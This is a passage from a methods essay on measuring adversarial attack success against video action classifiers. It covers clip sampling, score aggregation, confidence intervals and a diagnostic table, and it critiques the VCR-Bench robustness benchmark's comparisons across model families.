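Resampling can replace these formulas. Anglin compared a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random, with a hierarchical bootstrap, which also draws observations within each group. The hierarchical version was more accurate when each person had written a moderate number of texts and too cautious when each had written only a few. For clips, the cluster version still seems better. The ten clips are usually all that the classifier reads, not a random selection, and drawing some of them twice would separate them from the video label they produced.

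A test in which the attack never succeeds also leaves some uncertainty about its true success rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate with at most a 5% chance of error takes 299 trials without a failure. The trials have to be approximately independent, so ten clips from each of 30 videos would fall well short.

### Changing one setting at a time

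After the main test, the evaluator can vary the offset, the overlap and the aggregation rule separately. To vary the offset, the evaluator keeps the saved videos unchanged and starts the classifier one frame later each time, up to the length of the stride. The report should give the average, lowest and highest success rates across these offsets.

Overlap is harder to isolate, since fitting more clips into a video of fixed length also makes them overlap more. One solution is to compare sets with the same number of clips. In the ten-second example with ten clips, the first, fourth, seventh and tenth don't overlap, while the fourth to seventh do. Comparing the averages over these two sets shows whether overlap makes a difference, although the second set also covers less of the video.

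The aggregation rule is the easiest to change, because the evaluator can recalculate every label from the stored scores. In MMAction2, the `average_clips` setting selects between averaging scores and averaging probabilities, as *Tutorial 1* shows. The recalculated labels show how an attack prepared for one rule performs against another. To test an attacker who knows the new rule, the evaluator has to run the joint attack again.

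When the attack uses a surrogate model, two more runs can show whether the new network or the new sampler makes it fail. One gives the surrogate the target's clips, and the other gives the target clips cut the way the attacker expected. If the attack fails only in the first run, the sampler is the problem. If it fails only in the second, the network is. If the attack succeeds in both runs but still fails on the real target, the combination of the two changes is the cause.

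### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

| Result | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fools most clips, each toward a different class, and the video keeps its label | An untargeted attack pushed the clips in different directions | Attack every clip toward one shared wrong class |
| Most fooled clips agree on a class, but the video keeps its label | The attack stopped as soon as each clip's label changed | Run the full number of steps and compare the margins |
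| The attack works on clips that the attacker cut but not on those the system cuts | The clips start at other frames or skip frames differently | Score the saved video at every offset and look for success to return at zero |
| Every clip with an altered frame fails, but the video keeps its label | Too few clips read the altered frames | Compare frame numbers, then alter frames that the other clips read |
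| Separate attacks succeed on overlapping clips, but the saved video does not | The shared frames need conflicting changes | Compute one perturbation for all the clips together |
| Some video labels change although few of their clips fail | One extreme clip dominates the average, or the clean clips had small margins | Recalculate the label by majority vote and inspect the clean scores |
| More videos than clips fail, and most clips fail in those videos | Aggregation amplifies a majority | Average fewer clips and see whether the gap shrinks |
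| The rates are equal, and each video loses all or none of its clips | Successes cluster in the easier videos | Lower the budget and see whether this pattern persists |
| Both rates are close to 100% | The attack is too strong to show any effect of aggregation | Lower the budget until some clips survive |
| Random noise changes almost as many labels as the attack | The clean margins are very small | Compare the clean margins of changed and unchanged videos |

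Near-perfect success on both clips and whole videos is not good evidence that clip results carry over. Kaur describes a similar problem in red-team testing, where a method that succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models can't be used to tell them apart. The budget should therefore be low enough that the attack fails on perhaps 30% to 80% of clips.

Several causes can occur together. For example, an attack that stops early may also push clips toward different classes. Running it for the full number of steps would then enlarge the margins for those classes without changing the video label. The attack would have to target the same class in every clip to show how vulnerable the system is.

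A complete result fits into a few lines. For the invented example, it could read: "We attacked 200 videos that the model initially classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255 on every frame. The model's video label came from the mean of the probabilities over ten centre-cropped clips. The attack fooled 65% of clips (95% interval 60 to 70) and changed 59% of video labels (52 to 66). The video rate was 6 percentage points lower than the clip rate (1 to 11)." The noise result and the range over offsets would follow.

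### What VCR-Bench measures

No published benchmark appears to follow this whole procedure, but VCR-Bench already provides much of what it requires. Plinskiy and colleagues released it in October 2026 because earlier robustness results came from scattered, incompatible implementations. It includes 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. It counts an attack as successful when the attack changes a correct video label to a wrong one, and it also records image quality, running time and memory use.

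The experiments cover less than the software supports. They use 100 videos from Kinetics-400, so they include at most 100 of its 400 classes. The summary by model covers 19 classifiers, and the defence results cover six defences and seven attacks.

The success rates are hard to compare between models without the clip counts from the run configurations, because averaging alone may make a model that uses ten clips look more robust than one that uses a single clip.

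Explaining the clean accuracy of TAdaFormer, a video transformer, also requires the run logs. The accuracy is 79.96%, but one pass over 100 videos can only give a whole percentage. The figure could be an average over several runs or come from a different number of videos.

The defence results show why a report should list ordinary and adaptive attacks in separate columns. Shuffling made almost no difference to accuracy under the iterated gradient sign attack, but the attacker in that test had probably adapted to it. If so, shuffling could still work against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

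### Does temporal aggregation matter more than model family?

Five results from the benchmark allow a rough check of the suggestion by Plinskiy and colleagues that temporal aggregation matters more than model family:

| Model | Average attack success | How the network handles time |
|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 49.50% | Transformer that adapts its weights to each frame |
| Temporal Shift Module (TSM) | 54.91% | Shifts features between neighbouring frames |
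| Temporal segment network (TSN) | 58.4% | Scores each snippet separately, then averages |
| TANet | 67.03% | Convolutional network that adapts its filters over time to each video |
| C2D | 69.2% | Pools over time |

The pattern is weak. TAdaFormer and TANet both adapt to the content of the video over time, but the attacks' success rates against them differ by 17.5 points. The attacks also fool TANet more often than TSN, whose network doesn't relate the snippets to one another.

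Sampling error could account for much of the ranking. A rate near 50% from 100 videos has a margin of error of about 10 points, or 11 if only 80 of the videos were classified correctly before the attack. Averaging over 14 attacks reduces this error only partly, because every attack uses the same videos. If the outcomes of different attacks on the same video have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls from 11 points to 8.

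When two models each have about 80 correct videos, the margin of error for the difference between them is around 15 points on a single attack. The 5.4-point gap between TAdaFormer and TSM is well within that margin. The gap between TAdaFormer and TANet is slightly outside it, but 19 models form 171 pairs, and some of those would differ by that much by chance. The benchmark stores a prediction for each video, so comparing the models on the same videos could be more precise.

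TSM and TSN make the fairest comparison, because TSM is essentially TSN with feature shifting added. They differ by only 3.5 points. The attacks that Ramesh Babu and colleagues compared don't settle which model is easier to fool either. On UCF-101, seven of ten attacks succeed more often against TSN, two against TSM, and one ties. On HMDB-51, another collection of action videos, the counts are five, four and one. These attacks also use perturbations of different sizes.

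Model family seems to affect how well a classifier handles natural corruptions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, which did not test attacks, found that transformers did better than convolutional networks and larger models did better than smaller ones. A transformer might therefore have a lower attack success rate partly because it tolerates any disturbance better. The random-noise run would help separate this general tolerance from resistance to the attack itself.

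To test the suggestion directly, researchers could train TSM and TSN on the same data with the same backbone, give both the same clips, and score each under several aggregation rules. Differences between the rules would show the effect of combining clips outside the network, while differences between the two models would show the effect of combining frames inside it. Adding a transformer of similar accuracy and size would show whether model family has a larger effect than either.
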